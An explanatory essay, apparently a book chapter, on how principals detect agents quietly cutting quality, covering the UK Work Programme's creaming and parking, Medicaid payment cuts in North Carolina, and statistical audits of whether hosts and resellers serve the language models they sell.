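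Results for new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance were persistently poor, and DWP had widened eligibility in a way that tended to bring harder cases into the group. After criticism from the media and parliamentary committees, DWP's performance managers pressed providers about these claimants, and results improved. This suggests that providers could have done better earlier, although other changes at the time may have contributed to the improvement.

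DWP assigned people to primes at random, which also allowed a more reliable test. Two primes in the same area should have received equally difficult cases, apart from chance. If disabled participants did much worse with one prime than with the other, case difficulty couldn't explain the difference. But the comparison would miss neglect that both primes practised equally.

An experiment could have detected shared neglect too. DWP could have chosen some red-rated participants at random and required providers to see them as often as green ones. By the standard sample-size formula, about 680 people in each arm, a tiny fraction of the programme's participants, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the job rate from 10 to 15 per cent. Records of adviser time, spending and specialist referrals for each person would also have helped, if someone other than the provider had assessed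 what the person needed.

### Why the safeguards were weak

The differential fees failed partly because a person's benefit was a poor guide to how hard that person was to place. A quarter of jobseekers aged 25 or over said they had a disability or long-term health condition. One provider told Rees and colleagues about a man on Jobseeker's Allowance who carried a mirror to ward off evil spirits. He was far from ready for work, but his benefit put him in one of the lower-fee groups. Some former Incapacity Benefit claimants needed little help, yet a provider could earn a large fee for them.

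Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, measured how much people varied within payment groups. They followed the employment of 528 people from a national household survey, all of whom would have fitted one of four payment groups, for about a year. They used each person's circumstances to estimate their chance of finding lasting work. About 37 per cent of the tenth with the best estimated chances found it, compared with less than 2 per cent of the tenth with the worst. Almost all the variation was within payment groups, so knowing someone's group gave virtually no help in predicting the outcome. The study shows how much providers stood to gain by sorting people, but not whether they did so.

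Ministers knew the groups were rough. Chris Grayling, then employment minister, defended them as simple to administer and sensible on average. But DWP can overpay if it sets the fee to cover the cost of helping a group's average member, because a provider that helps only the easiest members keeps the difference.

The second safeguard was a set of minimum service standards, which each prime wrote for itself. They varied between primes, and many were too vague to enforce. Carter and Whitworth add that participants often didn't know about the standards, how to complain, or that the Independent Case Examiner could take up their complaints. A common standard, such as one meeting a fortnight, would have given auditors something to check. It would also have reduced the freedom DWP had deliberately given providers, and might have forced them to hold meetings that did no good.

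DWP also set minimum performance levels. It estimated how many people in each main group would have found work without the programme, and required primes to beat that figure by at least 10 per cent. If 300 out of 1,000 people would have found work anyway, a prime needed 330 job outcomes. It could get all 30 extra jobs by helping the easiest cases and parking everyone else.

Carter proposes replacing the payment groups with bands based on each person's predicted chance of finding lasting work, with the highest fee for those with the lowest chance. This should reduce the gains from creaming, but her model explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in job outcomes. Providers could also learn more from a first interview than DWP had in its records, and favour the people who were easier to place within each band.

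Carter and Whitworth list other remedies, including paying more for each job as a provider gets further through its caseload, and paying for progress towards work as well as for jobs. Australia has published star ratings that compare providers' results after adjusting for the people and places they serve. This makes it harder for a provider to blame poor results on a difficult caseload. But if every provider parks the same kinds of people, those people's low job rates become part of the adjustment, and the ratings won't reveal the neglect.

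### Later programmes

The last participants joined the Work Programme in March 2017. The Work and Health Programme followed that November and concentrated on disabled people and other priority groups. The *Work and Health Programme evaluation*, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes four local authorities where the government also funded job centres to provide an equivalent service. DWP could use the job centres as a standard for judging the contractor, provided that similar people went to both.

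A more specialised programme may leave less room for creaming because its participants differ less from one another. But if places are limited, someone has to choose who gets them, and cherry-picking becomes possible again. Voluntary schemes such as Connect to Work, which local authorities began to run in 2025, carry the same risk because a provider can discourage difficult applicants from joining.

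## Medicaid, when federal rules protect eligibility

Between 2020 and 2023, American states were in much the same position as the Work Programme's providers. The federal government paid them extra for Medicaid health insurance on condition that they removed almost nobody from it. States could still reduce what enrollees got by dropping optional benefits such as adult dental care, limiting how much of a service each patient could use, or paying doctors less. Few states cut payments while the extra money lasted. More did later, and North Carolina's cuts in October 2025 drew loud protests, but nobody properly measured how they affected patients.

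### From Washington to the doctor's office

Medicaid covers about 81 million people and cost $919 billion in fiscal 2024, with the federal government paying 65 per cent, according to *Medicaid 101* (2026), an overview by the American health-policy research group KFF. The federal government is the first principal, and it sets minimum rules on who qualifies and what services they get. The states, as its agents, run the programme and may cover more people and services. Most states are also principals, because they hire private insurance plans, which pay doctors, hospitals and carers.

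A state that cuts spending keeps only its own share of the saving. If the federal government pays 65 per cent, the state has to cut almost $3 of care to save $1. For the adults whom states added under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government pays 90 per cent, so a state has to cut $10 of care to save $1.

A plan has a stronger reason to economise because the state pays it a fixed monthly sum per enrollee. To limit the gain from withholding care, most states require plans to spend a minimum share of this money, usually 85 per cent, on care and quality improvement. If a plan receives $1 billion and spends only $800 million on these, a state that enforces the minimum makes it repay $50 million, so the plan gains nothing by spending less than $850 million. But a plan can meet the minimum while some of its patients go without care.

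Doctors can stop taking Medicaid patients when a state cuts their fees. Suppose a visit costs a practice $85 and Medicaid pays $90. A 3 per cent cut lowers the fee to $87.30, which still covers the cost. A 10 per cent cut lowers it to $81, so the practice loses $4 a visit. The state has cut quality rather than coverage, since everyone stays insured, but the effect on a patient whom the practice turns away is like that of a coverage cut. Enrolment figures don't show this effect.

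### Extra money for keeping people enrolled

In March 2020 Congress raised the federal share of most Medicaid spending by 6.2 percentage points during the pandemic emergency. To qualify, a state could not tighten its eligibility rules or remove people already enrolled, unless they asked to leave or moved to another state.

The federal rules protecting eligibility made removing people from Medicaid very expensive for states. In the illustration below, a state spends $10 billion a year on Medicaid, all of it at an ordinary federal share of 50 per cent, and wants to cut $500 million.

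| Choice | Total spending | Federal share | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $10.0 billion | 56.2% | $4.38 billion |
| Remove enrollees who cost $500 million | $9.5 billion | 50% | $4.75 billion |
| Cut $500 million of benefits, if the rules allow it | $9.5 billion | 56.2% | $4.16 billion |

Cutting benefits would save the state $219 million, but removing people from Medicaid would leave it $370 million worse off because it would lose the extra federal money for everyone still enrolled.

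At first the rules did not allow the third choice. In the spring of 2020 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) reasoned that a person who loses a benefit has in effect lost eligibility for it, so a quality cut also counted as a coverage cut and broke the same condition. CMS reversed itself on 2 November 2020. Its new rule let states keep the extra money even if they dropped optional benefits, tightened the medical criteria for a treatment, controlled its use more strictly or charged patients more.

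Families USA's *Trump Administration Reverses Course on Medicaid Maintenance of Effort Provisions* (2020), a brief from a group that campaigns for wider health coverage, describes another way states could cut services under the rule. CMS sorted coverage into three tiers and let states move people to a package with fewer benefits within the same tier. A woman whose pregnancy coverage included breastfeeding support and parenting classes could lose both when the state moved her to the package for other adults, and she would still count as continuously enrolled. CMS acknowledged that moving people to limited coverage could deprive them of care for chronic conditions.

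*A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead* (Hinton, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two states cut provider payment rates in fiscal 2023 and only one did in fiscal 2024. It explains that extra federal money generally let states avoid such cuts during the emergency. The ban on removals therefore didn't push states into cutting payments, but this is little evidence of what they would do under a ban without extra money.

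In January 2023 a federal court in Connecticut, in *Carr v. Becerra*, temporarily blocked part of the rule for some people who had lost fuller coverage under it. Congress had already set 31 March 2023 as the end of the enrolment protection. States went back to checking everyone's eligibility, and by June 2025 enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme had fallen by 18 per cent to 77.7 million, still 9 per cent higher than before the pandemic.

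### North Carolina's ten weeks of lower payments

North Carolina's legislature had underfunded Medicaid for several years, and the state's health department had filled the gaps with federal pandemic money and other funds. In 2025 those funds were gone, and the department calculated that it needed another $819 million to keep services and payments as they were. The legislature provided $600 million, of which $100 million had to be spent on administration and related costs, so the programme was $319 million short.

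In a letter to legislators on 11 August, the state's health secretary, Devdutta Sangvai, wrote that there were only two ways to close the gap: cutting optional services or paying providers less. Federal rules require states to pay plans enough to cover their expected costs, so he could not simply shift the loss to the plans. The letter, from NCDHHS (2025), the state's Department of Health and Human Services, does not discuss narrowing eligibility. It lists these cuts, most of them planned for 1 October:

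| Payment or service | Planned cut |
|---|---|
| All providers | At least 3% |
| Acute care hospitals, nursing homes and psychiatric residential treatment centres | 10% |
| Intermediate care facilities | 8% |
| Behavioural therapy, mainly for people with autism | 10% |
| Monthly payments to the main private plans | 1.5%, backdated to 1 July |
| Drugs such as semaglutide, when prescribed for obesity | No longer covered |

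The department preferred payment cuts partly because they were easier to reverse than the loss of a whole service. It had begun covering the obesity drugs only in 2024, expecting them to prevent costly illness later. It still expected this, but could no longer afford to wait for the savings.

Providers stood to lose far more than $319 million, because the state also gave up federal money with every dollar it saved. News From The States reported that the department estimated the loss at $1.1 billion.

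Legislative leaders called the cuts unnecessary. Republican budget writers said there was enough money to last until April without them, according to *Governor Stein Reverses Medicaid Cuts After Lawsuits Look to Block Them* (2025). But the fiscal year ran to the end of June. Saving $319 million over the nine months from October meant cutting about $35 million a month, while waiting until April would have meant cutting about $106 million a month for three months. Waiting made sense only if the legislature was going to provide more money. Both chambers had proposed another $174 million, which everyone apparently agreed would last the year, but they couldn't agree on a budget.

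### What happened to patients

More than 200 people with disabilities, carers and health workers protested against the cuts at the state capital in October, and the first of a series of lawsuits over them reached judgment in November. This conflicts with Klein's view that dilution attracts little attention. Every provider received a notice giving the exact percentage it would lose, and providers had associations, lawyers and sympathetic patients. A payment cut is therefore announced to doctors, but patients can't tell from the fee schedule which of their doctors will leave.

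The evidence of harm to patients consists mostly of individual accounts. WBHM's *States are cutting Medicaid provider payments long before Trump cuts hit* describes Ysadore Maklakoff, a severely disabled teenager who qualified for 112 hours of skilled nursing a week and got 50 in a good week. His dentist had announced that the practice would stop taking Medicaid patients in November. The payment cut may well have prompted the dentist's decision, but the nursing shortfall was mostly an older problem, because his mother often couldn't find nurses even before the cut.

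Baxley and Fredde (2025), who cover health for a North Carolina news site, report what operators of adult care homes told a court. Some said they had reduced staff and delayed maintenance. Others said they had stopped taking emergency placements of people who had allegedly suffered abuse or neglect elsewhere. One owner said he was considering discharging residents so that he could legally employ fewer staff. The cut in payment per resident was starting to reduce the number of residents these homes served.

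These operators were suing for higher payments, so they had a reason to describe the worst. Advocates also circulated a survey of 345 people by the state's Council on Developmental Disabilities. Most reported lower wages, disrupted services or distress, though some had felt no direct effect yet. Neither the survey nor the testimony can show how many patients lost care, or how many would have lost it anyway.

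In the same August letter, Sangvai also warned that a shortage of administrative money was forcing the department to scale back its checks on quality and compliance. In terms of the choice inequality, the shortfall gave the state a reason to cut quality and made it less likely to detect the effects.

The courts ended the dispute over payment rates. A judge sided with more than 20 parents of autistic children, who argued that singling out their children's therapy for a 10 per cent cut discriminated against disabled people. On 14 November another judge temporarily restored the care homes' rates, and three more lawsuits followed. On 10 December, ten weeks after the cuts began, Governor Josh Stein ordered the department to restore all rates to their September level. The $319 million gap remained, according to the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Continues to Stand Up For 3 Million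 Medicaid Patients* (2025). The department told providers in *Update on NC Medicaid Rate Reductions* (NCDHHS, 2025) that it had no other responsible way left to manage the gap.

### More states added benefits than cut them

North Carolina was atypical. Hinton and colleagues surveyed Medicaid officials in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., between June and October 2025, and 48 of the 51 programmes responded.

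| States reporting | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, done or planned |
|---|---|---|
| New or improved benefits | 37 | 36 |
| Benefit cuts or limits | 3 | 4 |
| Higher payment rates for at least one type of provider | 47 | 41 |
| Lower payment rates for at least one type of provider | 6 | 6 |

On this evidence, most states were not quietly cutting back their programmes while keeping people enrolled. But six states cut payments, up from one or two in each of the previous years. Idaho cut all its payments by 4 per cent in September 2025 to save $36.8 million. The head of one small Idaho hospital said it had less than two days' cash for wages.

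The table counts states, not dollars or patients, so a new benefit for a few hundred people counts as much as a cut affecting a million. It also leaves out some changes that providers would call cuts. Colorado reversed a 1.6 per cent increase, and California paused planned increases for primary care and some other services. Hinton and colleagues count neither as a reduction.

A state can also cut the real value of its payments by leaving fees unchanged as costs rise. If costs rise by 3 per cent a year, a fee frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its value. That is more than twice North Carolina's steepest cut, but the state sends no notice and a survey of rate changes would not pick it up. The North Carolina letter mentions providers who had gone more than a decade without an increase.

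The benefit counts exclude care at home, where states already limit both who gets care and how much. KFF's *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending in 2026* surveyed officials in 49 states about these limits. Thirty-five states capped the number of people in at least one of the special programmes that deliver most home care, and 35 capped spending per person in at least one. Thirty-three limited hours or visits for some services. The survey recorded which limits existed but not when a state tightened one, so a state that lowered its cap from 40 hours a week to 30 would give the same answer as before.

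### What each kind of cut costs to administer

North Carolina announced its payment cuts about seven weeks before they took effect. In that time it had to notify providers and patients, update contracts and computer systems, and inform CMS. NCTracks' *NC Medicaid Rate Reductions*, a notice from the state's claims system, shows that the department then applied the percentage cuts to the procedure codes in its fee schedules. No clerk had to make decisions about individual patients. The department's chief actuary said officials had spent months planning for a shortfall, but most of the work would have been the same for 3,000 patients as for three million.

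Narrowing eligibility requires states to assess people individually. The largest current example is the work requirement in the 2025 tax and spending law. From 1 January 2027, or sooner if a state chooses, most adults covered through the Affordable Care Act expansion must show that they work, study or volunteer enough, or that they are exempt. States need systems to verify this, staff to process documents, notices to warn people, and hearings for people who dispute a decision.

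Horstman and Coleman, in *States Are Planning Their Responses to H.R. 1 Cuts in Medicaid Funding*, put the cost of earlier work requirements at between $6 million in New Hampshire and $271 million in Kentucky. These figures go back to *Medicaid Demonstrations*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO collected estimates from five states:

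| State | Estimated cost of administering a work requirement |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | $6.1 million |
| Arkansas | $26.1 million |
| Indiana | $35.1 million |
| Wisconsin | $69.4 million |
| Kentucky | $271.6 million |

The figures were estimates, although Horstman and Coleman describe them as costs of implementation, and a court blocked Kentucky's requirement before it began. The estimates vary widely partly because states differed in how many people they would have to check and how much new software they needed.

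Arkansas removed about 18,000 people from Medicaid in 2018. The state's own estimate of its administrative costs works out to roughly $1,450 per person removed. If each person had cost Medicaid $7,000 a year, the state would save only $700 of that, because the federal government pays 90 per cent. The federal government also pays much of the administrative cost, so this doesn't prove that Arkansas lost money, but a state has to keep people off Medicaid for some time before the savings cover the cost of removing them.

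Costs under the new law look similar. Arizona's Medicaid agency asked for $71.4 million to implement it. Georgia, which already runs a work requirement, spent $54 million on administration, twice what it spent on coverage, according to GAO figures cited in the Medicare Rights Center's *States Already Cutting Medicaid, Massive Federal Cuts Yet to Come*. The ratio is high partly because few people have enrolled. Georgia also had to set up a programme from scratch, because it used its requirement to admit new people rather than remove existing enrollees.

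The payment cut was also easier to undo. Stein restored the old rates with one order, while a state that regrets removing 18,000 people has to find them and get them to apply again. But this comparison understates the burden of payment cuts because it counts only the work of the state's administrators. Providers had to rework their budgets, patients had to look for new dentists, and the state had to defend itself in court.

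The large sums pay for a formal eligibility test, with notices and hearings that let people challenge the result. An understaffed office can ration informally without a test, notices or hearings.

### Counted removals and uncounted refusals

When people lose Medicaid, the drop appears in enrollment figures fairly quickly. KFF's *A Look at Medicaid Enrollment Trends Using Different Data Sources* describes monthly federal counts, more complete federal records that come out later, the states' own websites and a national household survey. An unexpected fall in one of these is easy to check against another.

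By KFF's count, states removed more than 25 million people from Medicaid between the end of the pandemic protection and September 2024. About 69 per cent of them lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as a missing form. Like the fall in SNAP caseloads, the total includes both eligible people who never saw a renewal letter and people who no longer qualified, so it doesn't show how many removals were wrong.

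A state must normally give someone at least ten days' notice before ending their Medicaid, and offer a hearing. A person who requests one in time can usually keep the coverage until the decision. A high share of successful appeals would be a sign to a principal that the state was making mistakes. But as with the welfare claimants Super describes, the people least able to deal with forms are also the least likely to appeal.

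A Medicaid patient who can't find a dentist usually has no denial notice to appeal, because no one has filed a claim. Federal rules let members of private Medicaid plans appeal when a plan fails to provide a service on time, as the state defines it, but patients have to know this and start the appeal on their own. If a state drops a benefit for everyone, it doesn't have to grant a hearing to someone who objects only to the change in the law.

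Federal payment audits also miss patients who were never seen, because the reviewers look for payments that a state should not have made, and an appointment that never happened leaves no payment to review. CMS estimated that about 6 per cent of Medicaid payments in 2025 were improper, mostly because of missing information or paperwork.

Home nursing is easier to check, at least in principle. The state had authorised 112 hours a week for Maklakoff, and his carers had to bill for the hours they worked. Comparing authorised and billed hours for every such patient would reveal the shortfall without interviews. Most care has no such benchmark, because doctors don't authorise a fixed number of check-ups, and patients who never get to see a doctor have nobody to authorise their care.

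### Telephoning the doctors on the list

The most direct test is a *secret-shopper survey*, in which callers pose as Medicaid patients, telephone a random sample of practices and record whether they get an appointment and how long they would have to wait. The practices don't know they are being audited, so they can't treat the callers better than real patients.

*Access to Care: Provider Availability in Medicaid Managed Care*, published in 2014 by the inspector general of the federal health department, reports on calls to 1,800 doctors and other providers whom private plans listed in their networks. Slightly more than half could not offer an appointment. The callers couldn't find 35 per cent at the address given, another 8 per cent said they weren't in the plan, and 8 per cent weren't taking new patients. Among those who offered appointments, the median wait was two weeks, but more than a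 quarter of waits were longer than a month.

A regulator who only counted names in the directories would have thought the networks were twice their actual size. A patient can call the next name, so this doesn't mean that half of patients went without care. The figures also mix neglected directories with real shortages of doctors.

*Phantom Networks* (2022), by Zhu, Charlesworth and colleagues, found a similar problem without telephone calls, by comparing Oregon's Medicaid directories with claims for payment. About 58 per cent of the mental health and primary care listings they checked were for providers who didn't appear to be seeing Medicaid patients. Among professionals who prescribe mental health drugs, the figure was 67 per cent. Claims data are cheap to search and cover every provider, but they can't show how long a new patient would wait.

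Secret shoppers can also help show whether payment affects access. In 2013 and 2014 the federal government temporarily raised Medicaid's primary care fees to Medicare's level. Polsky, Richards and colleagues had callers seek appointments in ten states before and after the increase, some claiming to have Medicaid and others private insurance. Their article, *Appointment Availability after Increases in Medicaid Payments for Primary Care* (2015), reports that the share of Medicaid callers who got an appointment rose from 58.7 to 66.4 per cent. The share didn't change for privately insured callers, so a general increase in available appointments is an unlikely explanation.

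Detecting a change of that size takes about 615 calls before and 615 after, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. North Carolina could have paid for that many calls with a tiny fraction of $319 million. But the fee increase was large, averaging about 73 per cent nationwide. If the effect is proportional, a 10 per cent cut would lower the share of successful calls by only about one percentage point, which would take more than 35,000 calls in each round to detect. The effect may not be proportional, since a practice close to breaking even can leave Medicaid all at once. Still, a survey that easily shows poor access may be far too small to show that a particular payment cut made it worse.

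Nor do the callers learn anything about the visit itself. A doctor who sees every Medicaid patient promptly for four minutes would pass.

In 2024 CMS adopted a rule requiring states with private Medicaid plans to commission independent secret-shopper surveys every year. The surveys must check the plans' directories and test whether plans meet maximum waits of 15 business days for routine primary care and 10 for outpatient mental health care at least 90 per cent of the time. This gives auditors a national standard they previously lacked. The waiting-time limits apply only to contract years starting on or after 9 July 2027, and the survey requirement takes effect a year later. Hinton and colleagues noted in November 2025 that Congress or the Trump administration could still delay or overturn the 2024 requirements.

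### Who can object to low payments

Federal law requires a state to pay enough for Medicaid patients to have the same access to care as the general population in their area. Providers are well placed to notice when a state pays too little, but since 2015 they have had little power to enforce this requirement in federal court.

In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), organisations that cared for disabled people in Idaho sued the state for paying them too little. Lower courts ruled for them, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that providers could not use the Constitution's supremacy clause, or the courts' general power to stop unlawful conduct, to enforce Medicaid's payment standard. The majority reasoned that Congress had left enforcement to the federal health secretary, who can withhold money from a state that breaks the rules, and that the standard was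 so broad that judges would struggle to apply it.

The second point has some merit, because a judge would have to decide how many dentists are enough and how much each should earn, and CMS can study those questions better than a court can. But withholding Medicaid money from a state with too few doctors could leave its patients with even fewer, so the threat isn't very credible. In the choice inequality, the nominal penalty is large, but the chance that the state will have to pay it is small.

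CMS can also refuse to approve a rate cut. KFF's *Payment Rates for Medicaid Home Care in 2026* reports that CMS officials told states they might not approve lower rates for home care workers if the change would reduce spending on any service category by more than 4 per cent. A state could stay below such a threshold while cutting the rate for one service deeply. If one therapy accounts for 30 per cent of a category's spending, a 10 per cent cut to its rate reduces the category's spending by only 3 per cent, assuming patients get as much therapy as before.

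The Supreme Court also limited patients' options in 2025, when it ruled in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that they can't sue to enforce their right under the Medicaid law to choose any qualified provider. The North Carolina parents avoided these obstacles by complaining of discrimination instead of low pay. Their lawyer told the court that they would not have been in court if the state had applied one equation to everybody. A state might conclude from the case that it is safer to cut every provider's pay by the same percentage, however many patients lose their doctors.

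## Testing whether a host serves the language model it sells

A customer who buys access to a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, can test the supplier much as the secret shoppers tested Medicaid's doctors. The customer is the principal and pays a host, the agent, to run a named model. The host provides an *endpoint*, a network address where the customer sends prompts and gets text back. The customer doesn't see which model wrote the text.

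A host can save money by turning customers away, but it loses their fees, and they notice this cut in coverage at once because they get an error message instead of a reply. The host can instead cut quality by serving everyone with a cheaper model than the one it sells, and keep collecting the fees. Customers still get fluent replies, and an occasional bad one doesn't prove that the host switched models, because the real model makes mistakes too.

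### What a cheaper model saves

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, numbers set during training and used to calculate each reply. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, has 405 billion of them. At the common precision of 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the host needs at least 11 chips just to store the weights.

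*Quantization* stores the weights at lower precision, like rounding 0.7368 to 0.74. At 8 bits, the same model fits on six chips, and at 4 bits on three. A host could also switch to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, which needs only two chips at 16 bits. These chip counts don't include working memory.

Compressing a model often does little visible harm. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 78.2 per cent for the original. They note that a host may also switch models without intending to cheat, because the right one is overloaded.

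Resellers, which pass requests on to models that other companies run, can save much more. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.15 from the small open model gpt-oss-120b. A reseller that charged the Opus price for output but served gpt-oss-120b would keep more than 99 per cent of the money.

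### Why the customer can't just ask

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family, such as Gemma, but correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time. A host can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to call itself Llama.

The customer also can't test the host by running the right model elsewhere and checking whether the replies are identical. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt produces different replies. Even when Cai and colleagues set the models to always take the most probable token, the replies from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copies. The researchers attribute the mismatches to differences in software and tiny variations in how chips do arithmetic.

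A customer can still compare *output distributions*, meaning how often each model gives each possible reply. A weaker model may give the same reply as the advertised one on any single attempt, but over many attempts the two will use words at different frequencies.

### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

Such a comparison needs a trusted copy of the model as its reference. The auditor can run one if the model's weights are published, but has to use the developer's own endpoint if the model is closed.

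Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the host and the trusted copy and collect several replies to each. They then line up pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where the text matches. The distance between the two sets is

average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the host's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

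Suppose replies are 50 tokens long. On average, two replies from the trusted copy match in 12 positions, two from the host match in 14, and a reply from the trusted copy matches one from the host in 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance of 6 or more, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If only 8 of 1,000 such splits produce a distance that large, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

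Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, or 250 replies from each side of the comparison. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models compressed or altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they replaced one model with another, the test detected every swap except those between closely related Llama models, of which it detected only about three-quarters.

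*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that queries the host only once per prompt. For each of 100 prompts, the test collects one reply from the host and 100 from the trusted copy. It scores each reply by how far down its tokens appear in the trusted copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If the host's reply scores higher than 63 of the 100 trusted replies, its rank is 0.63. If the host is serving the right model, the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host's model keeps choosing tokens that are unlikely according to the trusted copy, the ranks bunch near 1.

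The test doesn't need repeated prompts, so the auditor can use ordinary questions from real users. But *DiFR* (2025) notes that it requires the trusted copy's token probabilities, while model equality testing needs only text. That requirement largely rules the test out for closed models.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests, allowing each 100 requests to the host. They averaged the chance of detection as the share of requests answered by a substitute model rose from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 39 to 64 per cent and model equality testing averaged 21 to 63 per cent. For 8-bit versions, neither test exceeded 16 per cent, and for two of the three models both were close to the false-alarm rate.

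Model equality testing also worked less well for Cai and colleagues than for its inventors. When a host had fully replaced smaller models with compressed versions, the test detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time. The published results therefore conflict on how well mild compression can be detected, but they consistently show that swapping in a different model is much easier to detect.

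### Substituting one request in ten

A host can also send only a fraction f of requests to the weaker model. The average difference from the model it sells then shrinks to f times its full size. Since halving the difference quadruples the sample an auditor needs, a test of averages needs about 1/f² times as many requests as it would if every request went to the weaker model.

Suppose graders score replies out of 100. The right model averages 80, the weaker one averages 70, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The table uses the same significance level and power as the ration audit.

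| Share of requests sent to the weaker model | Fall in the average score | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 32 |
| 50% | 5 points | 126 |
| 20% | 2 points | 784 |
| 10% | 1 point | 3,136 |

If the host substitutes another model on only a tenth of requests, the audit must be about 100 times as large, but the host also saves only a tenth as much. A company that sends a million requests a month can easily use 3,136 of them for testing, but a student who sends 500 can't run an audit that large.

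In experiments, Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from its 8-bit compressed version. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version, model equality testing flagged the mixture only about as often as it would flag an honest host.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do better in *KBF* with a test based on obscure facts. They look for numerical questions that a model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Other models tend to give different answers, so a high share of mismatches suggests a substitute. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a host had to divert 15 to 34 per cent of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models, before the test caught it 95 per cent of the time. For substitutes of similar quality, the threshold was 22 to 55 per cent.

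The auditor can also use the mismatches to estimate the share of requests diverted to a substitute. Suppose the right model fails to match its own earlier answers 4 per cent of the time, the substitute fails to match them 44 per cent of the time, and the host's replies fail 12 per cent of the time. The host has then diverted about (12 − 4) / (44 − 4), or 20 per cent, of requests. If the substitute's rate is only 24 per cent, the same result implies 40 per cent, so the auditor needs some idea of which substitute the host uses. The method also assumes that the host chooses which requests to divert at random.

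### What audits of hosts found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. They counted a host as honest if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and used a stricter 1 per cent false-alarm rate, so chance should account for fewer than one of the failures. The failures included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together passed on every model tested. Liang co-founded Together, but according to the paper, he did the work in his role at Stanford and nobody shared it with any of the hosts before publication.

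Failing the test shows that an endpoint's distribution of replies differs from the original model's, but not that its replies are worse. On a programming test, the distance between endpoints only moderately predicted the difference in their accuracy. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its replies were less varied. Changing the setting that controls randomness could produce both results without changing the model.

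Resellers of closed models have done worse. OpenAI and Anthropic openly limit their coverage by not selling access in some countries, which helps create a market for unofficial resellers there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers used in 187 research papers. They tested three in depth between September and December 2025, comparing eight models from each with the developers' own endpoints.

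The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official endpoint but about 37 per cent through the resellers. On a legal test, its accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

The resellers probably hadn't substituted another model, though. Zhang and colleagues also used *fingerprinting*, which sends a model probing prompts and finds the closest match to its replies in a library of known models' replies. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced or switched off the model's thinking, the extra text it generates to work through a problem before it answers. Generating that text costs money.

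The three resellers' MedQA scores were also almost identical, which suggests a common cause. They may have shared a supplier, or their software may have handled the thinking setting the same way. Eleven of the 17 services ran on the same open-source reselling program or its derivative, so a software fault is possible.

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, although the reseller charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI. In trials with known models, the fingerprinting method flagged honest endpoints only 3 per cent of the time. But Fang and colleagues, who are promoting a rival test, found that it flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints.

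Two of the fingerprint matches look doubtful. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched a small open model with 9 billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse. The resellers may have served something other than the official GPT-5, but probably not the small model.

### Audits for less than a dollar

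Tests of resellers have since become very cheap. Fang and colleagues' test costs about $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, plus a one-time cost to prepare the questions. It caught all 155 commercially plausible substitutions they tried among 16 models. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials with honest endpoints, though those trials alone can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

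They then tested 28 endpoints at six real resellers and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. At one reseller, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatched answers 48 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the real model. None of the endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash failed.

Fang and colleagues compared two prices for Claude Opus 4.6 at each of seven resellers. The cheaper version failed at five of them and the more expensive one at only one. Zhang and colleagues found that price didn't predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost, but their 24 endpoints covered different models and sellers, which makes a moderate effect of price hard to detect. A high price is still no guarantee, as with the reseller's GPT-4o mini.

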